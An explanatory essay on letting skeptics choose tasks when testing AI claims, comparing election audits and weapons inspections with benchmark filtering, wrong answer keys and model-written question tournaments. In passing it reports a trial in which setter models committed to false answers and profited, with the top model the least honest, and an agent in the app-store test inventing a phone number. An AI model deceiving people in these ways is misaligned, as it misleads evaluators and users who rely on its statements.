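### Precincts that the loser chooses

Election officials face a similar problem when they check machine counts against paper ballots. A full recount is expensive, so they usually recount a random sample of precincts by hand. A random sample is likely to catch errors that affect many precincts but often misses errors in only a few.

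Appel (2007), in *Effective audit policy for voter-verified paper ballots*, imagines a mayoral election in a city with 170 precincts and about 350 voters in each. A cheat needs to switch 2,000 votes, and could switch 20 in each of 100 precincts or 200 in each of ten. A 1% audit would recount two precincts. The chance that at least one of them was rigged is 83% if the cheat spread the switches over 100 precincts, but only 11% if the cheat used ten.

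By contrast, a losing candidate would notice 200 missing votes if their strongest neighbourhood suddenly voted the other way, though nobody would notice 20. At the time, New Jersey's candidates could ask a judge for a recount if they had "reason to believe" there was an error, but Appel says judges were very reluctant to order one without strong evidence. He proposed that officials recount a random 1% of precincts. A candidate could also choose up to seven more to be recounted, at their own expense and without having to prove anything first.

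The random sample also depends on the candidate's choices. When auditors calculate a sample size, they usually assume that no precinct has more than a certain amount of error, because a larger error would look suspicious and somebody would investigate. Dopp (2009), in *Checking election outcome accuracy*, points out that this assumption holds only if somebody has the right to investigate. Otherwise, a cheat can concentrate the fraud in fewer precincts, and the audit is less likely to catch it than its stated confidence level implies. Dopp therefore thinks that losing candidates must be able to add precincts to the random sample.

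The Brennan Center's *Post-Election Audits*, a 2007 review of state practices, also recommends letting candidates pick at least one precinct or machine to audit. It notes that such targeted checks are common in the financial industry.

Several states have given candidates some choice, though they treat the results differently. In places that used voting machines, Nevada's former rule, the Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 293.404* (2017), had the person demanding a recount choose 5% of the precincts, with a minimum of three. If the recount of those precincts differed from the original count by at least 1% or five votes, whichever was greater, officials could order a full recount. *NRS 293.404* (2025) no longer includes this step, and every recount now covers all the ballots.

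In Illinois, a candidate with at least 95% as many votes as a winner can choose up to a quarter of the precincts to be examined, at $50 each (10 ILCS 5/22-9.1). The findings can't change the declared result, but the candidate may still contest the election. Under Appel's proposal, a discrepancy in a chosen precinct would count as a reason to believe there were errors elsewhere, and the candidate could take it to a judge.

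Under all of these rules, results from the chosen precincts can justify looking further but can't determine who won. This is sensible because a candidate picks the precincts where the count is most likely to be wrong. When a claim about AI concerns a rate, the failures a skeptic finds should likewise only justify more testing. But AI evaluation has no equivalent of a full recount, because nobody can run an agent on every task it might get.

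### Keeping suspicion from becoming harassment

A right to choose can invite frivolous requests. Appel looked at New Hampshire, where candidates could demand a recount after any state general election. A legislative election typically led to about one demand, and state officials told him that frivolous ones were not a serious problem. Requests cost money there, and Appel also wanted candidates to pay, with a refund if the recount found a significant discrepancy. *Best Practices*, a guide to election audits, describes a stricter Minnesota rule from 2008 that refunded the candidate only if the recount overturned the result. Dopp objects to charging at all, because a suspicious precinct that the audit missed stays unchecked if the candidate can't afford the fee.

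Fees don't stop someone who profits from doubt. CDT's *De-Weaponizing and Standardizing the Post-Election Audit* (2022), a report from a technology policy group, lists the damage from sham election reviews, including lost trust in genuine results and new disinformation. Its policy options include common standards and credentials for auditors. Under Nevada's old law, the person who demanded the recount chose the precincts and could watch, but could not join the board that did the counting. The same safeguard would be useful in AI evaluations, where a skeptic who chooses the tasks shouldn't grade them.

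Officials can abuse their position too. Appel mentions two election workers in Ohio who were convicted of rigging the supposedly random choice of precincts for a recount of the 2004 election. The Brennan Center recommends that officials publish the unofficial results first and then draw the precincts in public. One simple method, which Dopp mentions, is to roll ten-sided dice. A developer and a skeptic could choose tasks the same way once they had fixed the version of the agent and numbered the tasks.

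### A right to inspect that nobody seems to have used

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a suspicious party even more power. Any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, and the accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its point of entry. The accuser must explain its suspicion and doesn't choose the inspectors, but it can ask to send an observer. If the accused state refuses the observer, the final report must record the refusal.

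The convention's 41-member Executive Council can block a request for an inspection that is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Three quarters of all members must vote to block it within 12 hours, so an abstention helps the accuser. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. After the inspection, the Council considers whether the accuser abused the right to request one and, if so, whether the accuser should pay some of the costs.

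These terms are much tougher on the accused state than a strike list, because it has no veto and the inspection goes ahead by default. An AI version might keep a skeptic's task unless four of five arbiters agreed within a day to reject it. The accused state can still protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, and a developer would want similar protection for its customers' data.

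No state appears to have demanded a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, despite plenty of accusations. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) argues that the US-led coalition should have demanded one in 2018, after a chemical attack in the town of Douma, instead of launching air strikes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) must still be ready to carry out such an inspection, as its *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) explains. But in October 2025, the OPCW reminded member states that its staff can't start an investigation themselves, while expressing concern about a growing number of allegations (OPCW, 2025).

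Governments may be reluctant to request an inspection because a request is a formal accusation, and a clean inspection would embarrass the accuser. The right to request one might still deter violations, just as Appel thinks recounts would deter fraud even if candidates rarely asked for them. But a right that nobody uses produces no evidence about whether a particular claim is true. Dopp wants the initial audit to include precincts chosen by the candidates, at no cost to them. This seems the better model for AI, because if every test includes some tasks chosen by skeptics, choosing them isn't an accusation.

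### Sixty random tasks and thirty chosen ones

A mixed test of the bookkeeping agent needs a list of tasks to draw from. Unlike election precincts, bookkeeping tasks have no complete list, and a developer who compiles one alone can leave out the awkward tasks. Suppose the two sides together collect 5,000 tasks that small firms gave their accountants last year and agree that these represent the domain. They draw 60 at random, and a group of skeptics picks 30 of the rest before seeing any results.

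The agent completes 55 of the random tasks and 21 of the skeptics' tasks.

The random score is 92%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 82% to 96%. Of the two scores, only this one directly estimates the success rate in the claim. It fits the developer's 90% well and practically rules out the 60% that the skeptic expected, but it doesn't prove that the true rate is at least 90%. An agent that completes 85% of all the tasks would score at least this high about one time in ten.

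The agent scored 70% on the skeptics' 30 tasks, which shows that the skeptics know something about its weaknesses. It failed their tasks 3.6 times as often as the randomly drawn ones, and if the two sets were equally hard, a gap at least this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But 70% isn't an estimate of how often the agent succeeds for customers, and a confidence interval wouldn't make it one, because the skeptics' tasks weren't drawn at random.

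Pooling the two samples gives 76 out of 90, or 84%. This score is meaningless, though it looks like a defeat for the developer, because it depends on how many tasks each side paid for. Either side could get the verdict it wanted by paying for more. If the skeptics had picked 300 tasks and found failures at the same rate, the pooled score would be 74%. If the developer had instead paid for 600 random tasks, it would be 91%.

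The nine failures on the skeptics' tasks are still worth examining. Suppose the skeptics picked eight tasks involving credit notes, which suppliers issue to cancel all or part of an invoice, and the agent failed six of them. It then failed three of the skeptics' other 22 tasks, or 14%, which isn't clearly worse than its 8% failure rate on the randomly chosen tasks.

This looks like a specific weakness, but the skeptics noticed it only after seeing the results. Nine failures can be sorted by currency, industry, length or month, and one of those groupings may well look striking by chance. The skeptics may also have picked unusually hard credit notes. The random sample can't show whether the weakness is real. If 5% of the tasks on the list involve credit notes, 60 random tasks should include only about three.

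The two sides therefore need a new random sample of only tasks with credit notes. They should first agree on which tasks qualify, then draw perhaps 40 from the 250 or so on the list, leaving out any that the agent has already attempted. Some election audits expand in a similar way. In Arizona, according to the Brennan Center, if a large enough discrepancy persisted after a second count by hand, officials expanded the audit to twice as many precincts, which they chose by lot.

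If the agent fails four of the 40, credit notes are about as hard for it as anything else, and the cluster was an accident or a result of how the skeptics picked items. If it fails 24, the weakness is real, and the failure rate on such tasks is about 60%, with an interval from roughly 45% to 74%.

Even a 60% failure rate on credit notes need not refute the claim, because they make up 5% of the list and so add only three percentage points to the overall failure rate. If the agent fails 6% of everything else, it still completes about 91% of the whole list. But a wholesaler whose work is 30% credit notes should expect the agent to complete only about 78% of it.

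## Checking that the chosen questions are fair

The bookkeeping agent failed nine of the skeptics' 30 tasks, but that count is accurate only if the answer keys were right. Perhaps the accountant who prepared one of them put a refund in the wrong month, and the agent lost a mark for putting it in the right one. A few mistakes like this do little harm in an ordinary test, but they do much more when people keep questions because a model failed them. Judged only by the model's failure, a question with a wrong key looks the same as a hard one.

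### Wrong keys collect among the failures

Suppose 2% of the answer keys in a set of 1,000 questions are wrong, and a model correctly answers 90% of the other 980 questions. It fails 98 of those and also appears to fail the 20 with wrong keys, assuming its answers never match a wrong key. Wrong keys then account for 20 of its 118 apparent failures, or about 17%. If the model instead answers 98% of the 980 correctly, it has only about 20 real failures, and wrong keys account for about half of its apparent failures.

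If a share k of the answer keys is wrong and the model gets a share a of the questions with correct keys right, wrong keys make up k/[k + (1 − k)(1 − a)] of its apparent failures.

| Accuracy on sound questions | Share of apparent failures caused by wrong keys (k = 2%) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 98% | 51% |
| 99.5% | 80% |

A set of questions can become less useful to a skeptic as models improve, even if the questions stay the same. *The Shared Word* (2026) gives a small example from a benchmark of Dutch word puzzles. Two strong models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, each gave three answers that the researchers first marked wrong and later accepted as correct alternatives. The best human solver gave one such answer, and the paper mentions none from the weak model in the same comparison.

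Keeping only the questions that several models fail makes the problem worse. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will fail about 10 of the 980 sound questions. Both will also appear to fail the 20 questions with wrong answer keys, which would then make up two thirds of the set. Real models tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the true share would be between 17%, the figure for one model, and 67%.

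Checking the questions that nearly every model fails can reveal wrong answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, compared such questions with the original exam materials and found two wrong keys among 73 multiple-choice questions (about 3%). The other questions that nearly every model failed were hard, depended on a picture, or referred to another question that the model couldn't see.

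It also helps to check whether the models gave the same wrong answer. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models missed. In one, every model chose to assess the patient and summon help, but the answer marked correct was to check the pulse. Two of that question's answer options were also cut off. The researchers treat such agreement as a sign that a question may be defective, but they recommend only a review because no independent clinician had examined the questions.

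Their caution is sensible, since agreement among models doesn't prove that the answer key is wrong. The first four chatbots given the car wash question all answered "walk", and a person who trusted the majority would have replaced a correct answer in the key with a wrong one.

### Failures that don't come back

Bad luck can also make a sound question look hard. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer a prompt correctly once and get it wrong the next time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a model can also answer a prompt correctly a few times and may still fail it later.

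Suppose a model errs at random on 10% of tries, whatever the question. A skeptic tries 1,000 questions once each and keeps the 100 that the model fails. The model scores 0% on those 100 because the skeptic kept only failures, but it will pass about 90 of them on the next try. A new version that is exactly as good would also pass about 90, so it would appear to have improved from 0% to about 90%.

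A different model could also score 90% overall by always failing the same 100 questions. One run can't distinguish the two models, but a second run can, because this model would get zero on those questions again.

The skeptic should check the answer keys before repeating the questions to see which ones a model fails consistently. Keeping only the questions that the model fails three times in a row removes nearly all the bad luck, since a model that errs at random on 10% of tries fails three in a row only once in a thousand. But it doesn't remove questions with wrong answer keys, which the model fails every time. If 2% of the keys are wrong and all the other failures are random at that 10% rate, wrong keys make up 17% of the questions kept after one failure and 95% of those kept after three. The published score should come from a fresh run, because the skeptic used the earlier runs to choose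 the questions.

### Adversarial NLI, Dynabench and inverse scaling

Researchers were building tests from examples that models got wrong well before today's chatbots. Adversarial NLI, from 2020, tests natural language inference, which means deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote examples while a model answered them live, and had an incentive to fool it. Other people then checked the examples that fooled the model. The researchers ran three rounds, each time training a new model on the examples from earlier rounds. Dynabench, a platform from 2021, made this a continuing process for several kinds of task.

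Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, examined how building test sets adversarially affects the results. They mostly studied an automatic method. Many simple classifiers, each using a large model's internal representation of the examples, try to answer every example, and the procedure discards those that most of them get right. They used 18 models as the filter and then tested all 18 on the remaining examples.

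Filtering made the questions harder. On one inference dataset, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After a strong model filtered the questions, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The ranking of the models also depended on which model did the filtering. When the filter and the tested model were based on the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places and never rose.

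Five crowdworkers had labelled each example, and they also agreed less about the examples that remained after stronger filtering. Some of these were probably difficult and others ambiguous or mislabelled, but Phang and colleagues couldn't tell how many.

The evidence is weaker for datasets written by people, because the study examined fewer of them. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, though, most models scored near chance, while RoBERTa-Large, the model the crowdworkers had been trying to fool, scored well below it. A model should get about a third of the questions right just by guessing, so a score well below that reflects how people picked the questions. For the same reason, a skeptic who develops questions by trying them on GPT-6 Astra shouldn't use them to show that Claude Fable is better.

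The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest announced in 2022, looked for trends instead of single failures. It offered up to $250,000 in prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. The organisers received 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes, all in the lowest tier. One winning task asked for a famous phrase with an unfamiliar last word, and larger models were more likely to give the usual ending.

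Google researchers then tried the 11 tasks on PaLM, which had taken about five times as much computing to train as any model in the contest. Performance kept getting worse with size on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. The researchers suggested that medium-sized models had become good enough to be distracted by something like the familiar phrase, but not good enough to ignore it. The original failures were real, but a prediction that performance would keep falling in larger models would have been wrong on seven of the 11 tasks.

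### The answer key to Humanity's Last Exam

By 2025, many popular tests were saturated, with leading models scoring above 90%. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the Humanity's Last Exam paper, gives this as the reason for building the exam. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers rejected any question that leading models could answer, then put the rest through two stages of human review.

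Leading models scored only 2.7% to 8% when the exam came out, and the University of Sydney (2026) explains that the filter caused this. The low scores still show that few questions passed the filter only because models happened to get them wrong. Otherwise, similar models would have answered many of them correctly on the next try. Later models scored much higher. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 65.0% by September 2026.

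Wrong answer keys were a bigger problem than luck. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published evidence directly conflicted with the answers to 29% of them, give or take about four points. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam, then ran its own check and found an error rate of 18%, or 25% when disagreement among its experts was counted differently.

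The filter probably made a careless process considerably worse, though how much worse depends on how many of the sound questions models could answer. If they could answer 90% of the sound questions submitted, wrong answer keys in only 4% of submissions would produce 29% after filtering. If they could answer only half, which is probably more realistic for such specialised questions, about 17% of submissions must have had wrong keys.

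Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each one, several models made eight attempts at it, and the researchers' own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions as published, corrected 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those items, they made up about a quarter of the exam.

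This estimate fits the other two fairly well. If it is right, a perfect expert could get only about 75% on the original exam, so Claude Fable 5.1's 65.0% would be much closer to the highest achievable score than it looks. But Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which has its own models to promote. They also used disagreement between the models and the answer key to flag possible errors. Wrong answers in the key that lowered models' scores were therefore easier to find than wrong answers that models happened to match, so the corrected scores may be slightly too high.

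### The danger of underclaiming

Skeptics who publish AI systems' failures can mislead people even when every answer key is correct. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, used "underclaiming" for statements that make AI systems seem less capable than they are. He thought researchers were doing this partly in reaction to hype.

Bowman's main argument about adversarial test sets is that if a model makes any mistakes at all, someone can collect enough of them to make a test on which it scores zero. Similar models will do badly on that test too, whatever their ability. The same method works on people. Many answer keys record a majority opinion, and a careful person will sometimes disagree with the majority, so someone could collect those cases into a test on which that person scores zero. Bowman therefore calls absolute scores on such tests "meaningless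 as measures of model capabilities".

Bowman found a paper that used Adversarial NLI to claim that language models ignore negation, without mentioning that crowdworkers had written the dataset's examples to fool a model.

Citing old failures as evidence about current systems causes similar trouble. In 2017, researchers showed that automatically altering reading-comprehension questions could cut the best system's score from 81 to 39 out of 100. By 2019 a newer system scored 69 on the altered questions, but people kept citing the 2017 result as though it described current systems. Using Marcus's 2022 counterexamples as evidence about today's image generators would be the same mistake.

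Bowman worries about underclaiming mainly because he takes the harms of AI seriously. A company that can see its system working well won't listen to critics who say it can't understand language, and may then ignore them when they correctly say it is biased. Underclaiming also leaves people less prepared for what later systems will do.

### How low performance can fall

There is still a good case for collecting failures on easy questions. A model that is usually excellent but occasionally makes an absurd mistake is hard to leave unsupervised, and its average score on difficult problems doesn't show how often that happens. Google DeepMind built Humanity's First Exam to measure how often models make such mistakes, and released it on November 24, 2026.

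*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses new questions modelled on popular social-media posts about silly AI mistakes. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. Each question had to be easy to explain and easy for people to answer without special knowledge. It also had to have "shock value", meaning that a leading model's failure would look absurd.

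At least one of five models also had to get each question wrong at least once in four tries each. This filter is much milder than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, because one wrong answer in 20 attempts is enough. A question that every model gets right 97% of the time still has a 46% chance of passing the filter. Models may therefore usually answer many of the questions correctly.

The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) explains that each family has one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layouts. The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and the variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

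Most of the drop from about 97% to 86% comes from a small error rate compounding over several tries. A model that errs at random 3% of the time gets four tries in a row right only 89% of the time. The drop therefore mostly shows how a 3% error rate would affect someone who needs four correct answers in a row, rather than revealing a hidden weakness.

The top five models also solved every family at least once in four attempts, so no family was too hard for them. This is reassuring about the answer keys, since the models would have failed any family in which every key was wrong.

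Kelly and colleagues avoid most of Bowman's criticisms. They report new runs on many models, including some newer than those in the filter, and they don't claim that a failure shows a missing ability. But their 86%, like the bookkeeping agent's 70% on the skeptics' tasks, doesn't estimate success in ordinary use, because they chose the questions partly for how embarrassing a failure would be. Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a test with representative tasks may find fewer new faults but give better evidence about reliability.

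Google also seems to want more faults found. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the company launched the exam with a three-week public contest offering $50,000 for tasks that leading models still fail.

### Rules for a hostile question

A developer can reasonably demand that skeptics be able to answer their own questions. In the bookkeeping example, the skeptic would give the arbiter a complete set of accounts for each task, with the reasoning, before the agent starts. This stops the skeptic from setting impossible tasks, and writing out a full solution will expose some mistakes.

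It isn't enough, though, because the skeptic may know something that isn't in the files. Suppose the owner of a firm uses the company van only at weekends, for family trips, and no document mentions this. The skeptic can correctly treat the fuel as a private expense, but the agent can't infer that from the files.

The arbiter should therefore give the same files to one or two accountants who haven't seen the answers. Their conditions should match the agent's as closely as possible. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people in experiments may get instructions and practice trials while the models get neither, and that a child can fail a psychological test by misunderstanding the wording of a question. Either side can have an unfair advantage. If the accountants can phone the client and the agent can't, for example, their success doesn't show that the task was fair to the agent.

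A human check can also make the test too easy. If good accountants make a mistake on 10% of tasks, two of them will both match a correct key only 81% of the time. Throwing out every task on which either one disagrees with the key would remove about a fifth of the sound tasks, and probably the hardest fifth. It's better to have the arbiter review these tasks. If both answers are defensible, the key can include both.

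The human check has to change for claims about superhuman ability. A skeptic can test such a claim with an open problem in mathematics that no human has solved, but someone must be able to recognise a wrong solution, which is often much easier than finding a right one.

The developer will still object to some tasks. Each objection should identify one defect and explain how it changes the answer, because "this task is unfair" is too vague for an arbiter to settle. The arbiter can check an objection like "Invoice 14 has no date, and the answer depends on which month it belongs to" in a few minutes.

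The objections should also come before anyone sees the results. If the developer could examine the nine failures and get three thrown out, the agent's score would rise from 70% to 78% (21 out of 27). Even if all three objections were correct, nobody would have looked as hard at the 21 successes, some of which may have had wrong answer keys that the agent happened to match. If someone discovers a defect only after the run, the arbiter should check a random sample of the successes too.

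### When models set the questions

Researchers have tried versions of these rules on language models that write questions for each other. This lets them study hundreds of disputes at little cost, but the question setters are models whose goals are set by their prompts, rather than people who doubt a claim.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes critique-resilient benchmarking for mathematics that people can no longer easily mark. There is no answer key, so an answer counts as correct if nobody can show a specific error in it.

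One model, the setter, first writes a question and its own answer, and all the other models try to find fault with them. If another model shows that the question is ambiguous or the setter's answer is wrong, the question is dropped and nobody scores. Otherwise, each of the other models answers it. The setter must then accept each answer or identify a specific error or an important missing step. Models that aren't involved in a dispute judge it, and it goes to people if the judges disagree.

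Marro and colleagues asked eight models to write one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. Pairing each question with the seven other models gave 2,464 contests. The fairness check removed 23% of these, even though the models had up to five attempts to write a valid question. GPT-3.5, the weakest question writer, wrote valid questions in only 8 of the 44 areas. The answering model won about 65% of the 1,897 contests that remained.

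The results then go into a formula that separates the answerer's strength from the setter's. The probability that the answerer wins is 1/(1 + e^−(β − α − δ)), where β is the answerer's strength, α is the setter's strength, and δ is how much harder the question is than that setter's usual ones. The answerer has an even chance if β equals α + δ, and an 88% chance if β is 2 higher than that. This deals with the possibility, which skeptic-chosen tests usually ignore, that a model may score low only because it faced better skeptics.

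The ratings agreed fairly well with the models' results on three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85, where 1 means the same order. People had to settle only 61 claims in the main experiment. Even GPT-3.5, the worst at answering, replaced the human judges and produced nearly the same ranking. This is encouraging for disputes about powerful models, because the arbiter may not need to be as capable as the model.

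An answer that survives criticism can still be wrong. When two models' answers to the same question both went unrefuted, they contradicted each other about 4% of the time, so at least one answer in each contradictory pair must have been wrong. An error that every model shares would not show up as a contradiction. The method also requires disputes that people can settle by checking something specific, such as whether a step in a proof is false. Marro and colleagues warn against extending it to subjects like ethics or creative writing, where people can't check an alleged error as easily.

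*SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) avoids disputes by allowing only questions about what a piece of code will print. A computer runs the code to get the answer, so nobody has to trust an answer supplied by the model that wrote the question. In each of 50 rounds, every model writes a question with nine wrong options, and every model answers all the questions, including its own. The rules reject questions too similar to ones the same model has already asked, so a model can't use one weakness 50 times.

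Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first of six models by a wide margin. Questions from four weaker models were enough to rank two stronger ones, and the order hardly changed when the stronger models added their own questions. A skeptic apparently doesn't have to be more capable than a model to write questions that measure its ability.

However, a setter who can answer a question may have chosen it for that reason. When Gould and colleagues counted only questions that the setter could usually answer, four of the six models did best, relative to their rivals, on their own questions. One model had no questions left because it couldn't reliably answer any it had written. Requiring setters to be able to answer their own questions therefore removes impossible questions but favours the setter, which matters if the skeptic works for a competitor and wants to show that its model is better.

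The game has other limits. A model that can run code would get every question right, and the questions might never expose a weakness that all the setters share.

A 2026 proposal called adversarial psychometrics starts from another flaw in the rule that setters must know the answer. The rule allows questions that don't test intelligence. For example, a setter always knows the answer to "What number am I thinking of?" It can also multiply two huge prime numbers and ask others to factor the result, which is practically impossible for anyone who doesn't already know the primes.

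The proposal rewards questions that models disagree about. In its protocol, SepaRank, one model, the setter, asks a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer. Several other models each estimate the probability that the committed answer is "yes". They score well if their estimates are close to the setter's answer, and the setter scores well if their estimates are widely spread. If the question is impossible, such as one about a secret, sensible models will all answer 50%, so the setter scores nothing and no judge has to rule that the question was unfair.

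In a trial with 11 models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.94 with the models' average scores on ordinary benchmarks, but the designers ran few games and the margins of error are wide. The trial also exposed a serious weakness, which is that nobody checks whether the committed answer is true. Setters who committed to a false answer about a program's output earned 2.4 times as much as those who committed to a true one. GPT-5.5, which finished first, was the least honest setter.

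The other models responded by studying the question setter's behavior instead of the question. In one game, the setter asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". An opponent answered 50% because it had noticed that the setter's record was unpredictable. That may be a good strategy in the game, but a skeptic and a developer could hardly use the result to settle a claim about arithmetic.

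## Running the model on a task the skeptic chose

Even when a task is fair and its answer key is right, an agent may fail because someone ran it badly. The scaffold may keep crashing, or the budget may be too small. Suppose an agent that can do the task completes it 90% of the time when run properly, and an agent that can't do it always fails. A failure is then 10 times as likely from an agent that can't do the task as from one that can. But if there is a 30% chance that the set-up is so poor that any agent would fail, that ratio falls to 2.7.

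Running more tasks on the same set-up doesn't help much. If the agent fails 20 tasks in a row on one set-up, the ratio rises only to 3.3 to 1, because a broken set-up would make it fail all 20. Failing one task on each of two unrelated set-ups gives 7.3 to 1. A skeptic with limited money should therefore pay for a second, unrelated set-up before more tasks.

Successes are easier to interpret. A bad scaffold can't make an incapable agent succeed, although a person who helps too much can.

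### Choosing who runs the agent

In the bookkeeping example, someone has to run the agent on the skeptic's 30 tasks. If the skeptic runs it, readers will believe the successes, since the skeptic had no reason to help, but they will question the failures. If the developer runs it, readers will believe the failures but doubt the successes. The developer might give the agent help that an ordinary customer wouldn't get, such as building a special tool for credit notes after seeing the tasks, or making 20 attempts and submitting the best one.

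A neutral team has no reason to favour either side, but it also has little incentive to do the extra work of repairing a scaffold. The arbiter can test the team's skill by asking it to reproduce a score that both sides accept, such as GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

For a claim about ability, the proponent should probably run the agent within a fixed budget. The proponent hands over the scaffold and instructions before seeing the tasks, and both sides agree on limits for money, time and human help. These limits become part of the claim, as they did in Marcus and Brundage's bet, and they can change the result. AutoResearchExam, a benchmark from the company Bespoke Labs, gives agents 24 hours for each of 29 research tasks, and the ranking of the models depends on how much of that time counts.

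Running a test for dangerous abilities badly helps the developer, so the safety skeptic should run the agent, with the developer's best scaffold and a generous budget. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, argue that evaluators who want early warnings should measure the best a model can do. They would even let people remove obstacles unrelated to the ability, such as a website's check for bots.

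Developers say they are building automated AI researchers, and their safety frameworks track models' ability to do AI research because models that improve their own successors might be very dangerous. A skeptic who doubts that models will soon have this ability expects the model to fail, and poor elicitation would make it fail. The skeptic therefore has the same incentive to elicit poorly as a developer who wants to report that a model is safe.

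### An app and two papers

Several leaders of CRUX, a project based mainly at Princeton University, are skeptics of this kind. They include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who are known for doubting that AI will soon start improving itself at a runaway pace. CRUX gives an agent one long, realistic task and then studies the records of what it did.

In the first CRUX test, the agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which meant publishing a privacy policy and passing Apple's review. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw, succeeded. Kapoor and colleagues report that it made two errors, forgetting where its credentials were and inventing a phone number for Apple's reviewers, and that a person had to fix one of them. The test cost about $1,000, of which $25 went to building and submitting the app and most of the rest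 to checking its status. The team presented the result as a warning about app-store spam and told Apple about it a month before publishing.

The app shows that this team can get an agent to complete a long task. It is weaker evidence of impartiality, because someone can doubt runaway progress and still expect an agent to publish an app.

The second test, from July 2026, was much closer to what the leaders doubt. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* and call their method a shadow evaluation. They took research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents could neither remember the answers nor look them up. One question was whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits, and control them, by changing the model's weights. The other was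 how to build an alarm for when a certain kind of model for tables of data becomes less accurate on new data.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional computing credits, and web access. The papers' authors then graded each agent's paper like a conference submission, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The personality paper got a 2 and the alarm paper got a 1.

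The agents did nearly all of the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments and debugged rented machines that kept crashing. Their first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own. But both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. Neither started again from scratch. The alarm agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that none would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

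Each agent could also send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

The graders had already answered these papers' questions in their own way, which may have counted against the agents. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that 6,749 scientists who rated AI-generated ideas derived from their own papers preferred ideas that resembled theirs. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, wrote in a side note that it "basically misses the point of our paper", which the agent had never seen. Africa wouldn't have put that remark in a real review, though, and most of the other criticisms concerned faults any expert could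 check, such as traits chosen without a reason and a possibly circular measure.

The graders were also co-authors of the study. The original authors had worked on their papers for months, and the study has no score for a human outsider given the same question and six days, so we can't tell how far below a person the agents fell.

### Was it the model or the set-up?

Cong Lu, who helped create an earlier automated research system called the AI Scientist, thinks the set-up was partly to blame. Lu said a more restrictive scaffold would easily have solved some of the problems, according to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story.

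The CRUX team had expected this objection. Before the runs, it gave twelve collaborators the full details of the scaffold and asked whether, if an agent fell short of even a moderate standard, a stronger scaffold could have fixed the problem. Eight said maybe, three said yes and one said no. Kirgis and colleagues write that two-thirds of respondents thought scaffold limits might explain a failed run. They seem to be counting only the eight who said maybe, which would understate the doubt by leaving out the three who said yes. But the respondents were forecasting, since nobody had yet seen the agents fail.

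The OpenClaw scaffold had a bug that crashed the session when it used Anthropic's reasoning models. After each crash, the team restarted the agent with a short summary of the error and a pointer to its files. This happened 14 times in the alarm run and five times in the personality run, and the agent lost some of its context each time.

The team doubts that the resets mattered much, because the two runs had very different numbers of resets but produced papers of similar quality. However, the run with 14 resets scored one point lower, and because the runs had different subjects and graders, that gap can't show whether the resets mattered. Resets could also explain some of the agents' failings, such as ignoring instructions they had acknowledged earlier.

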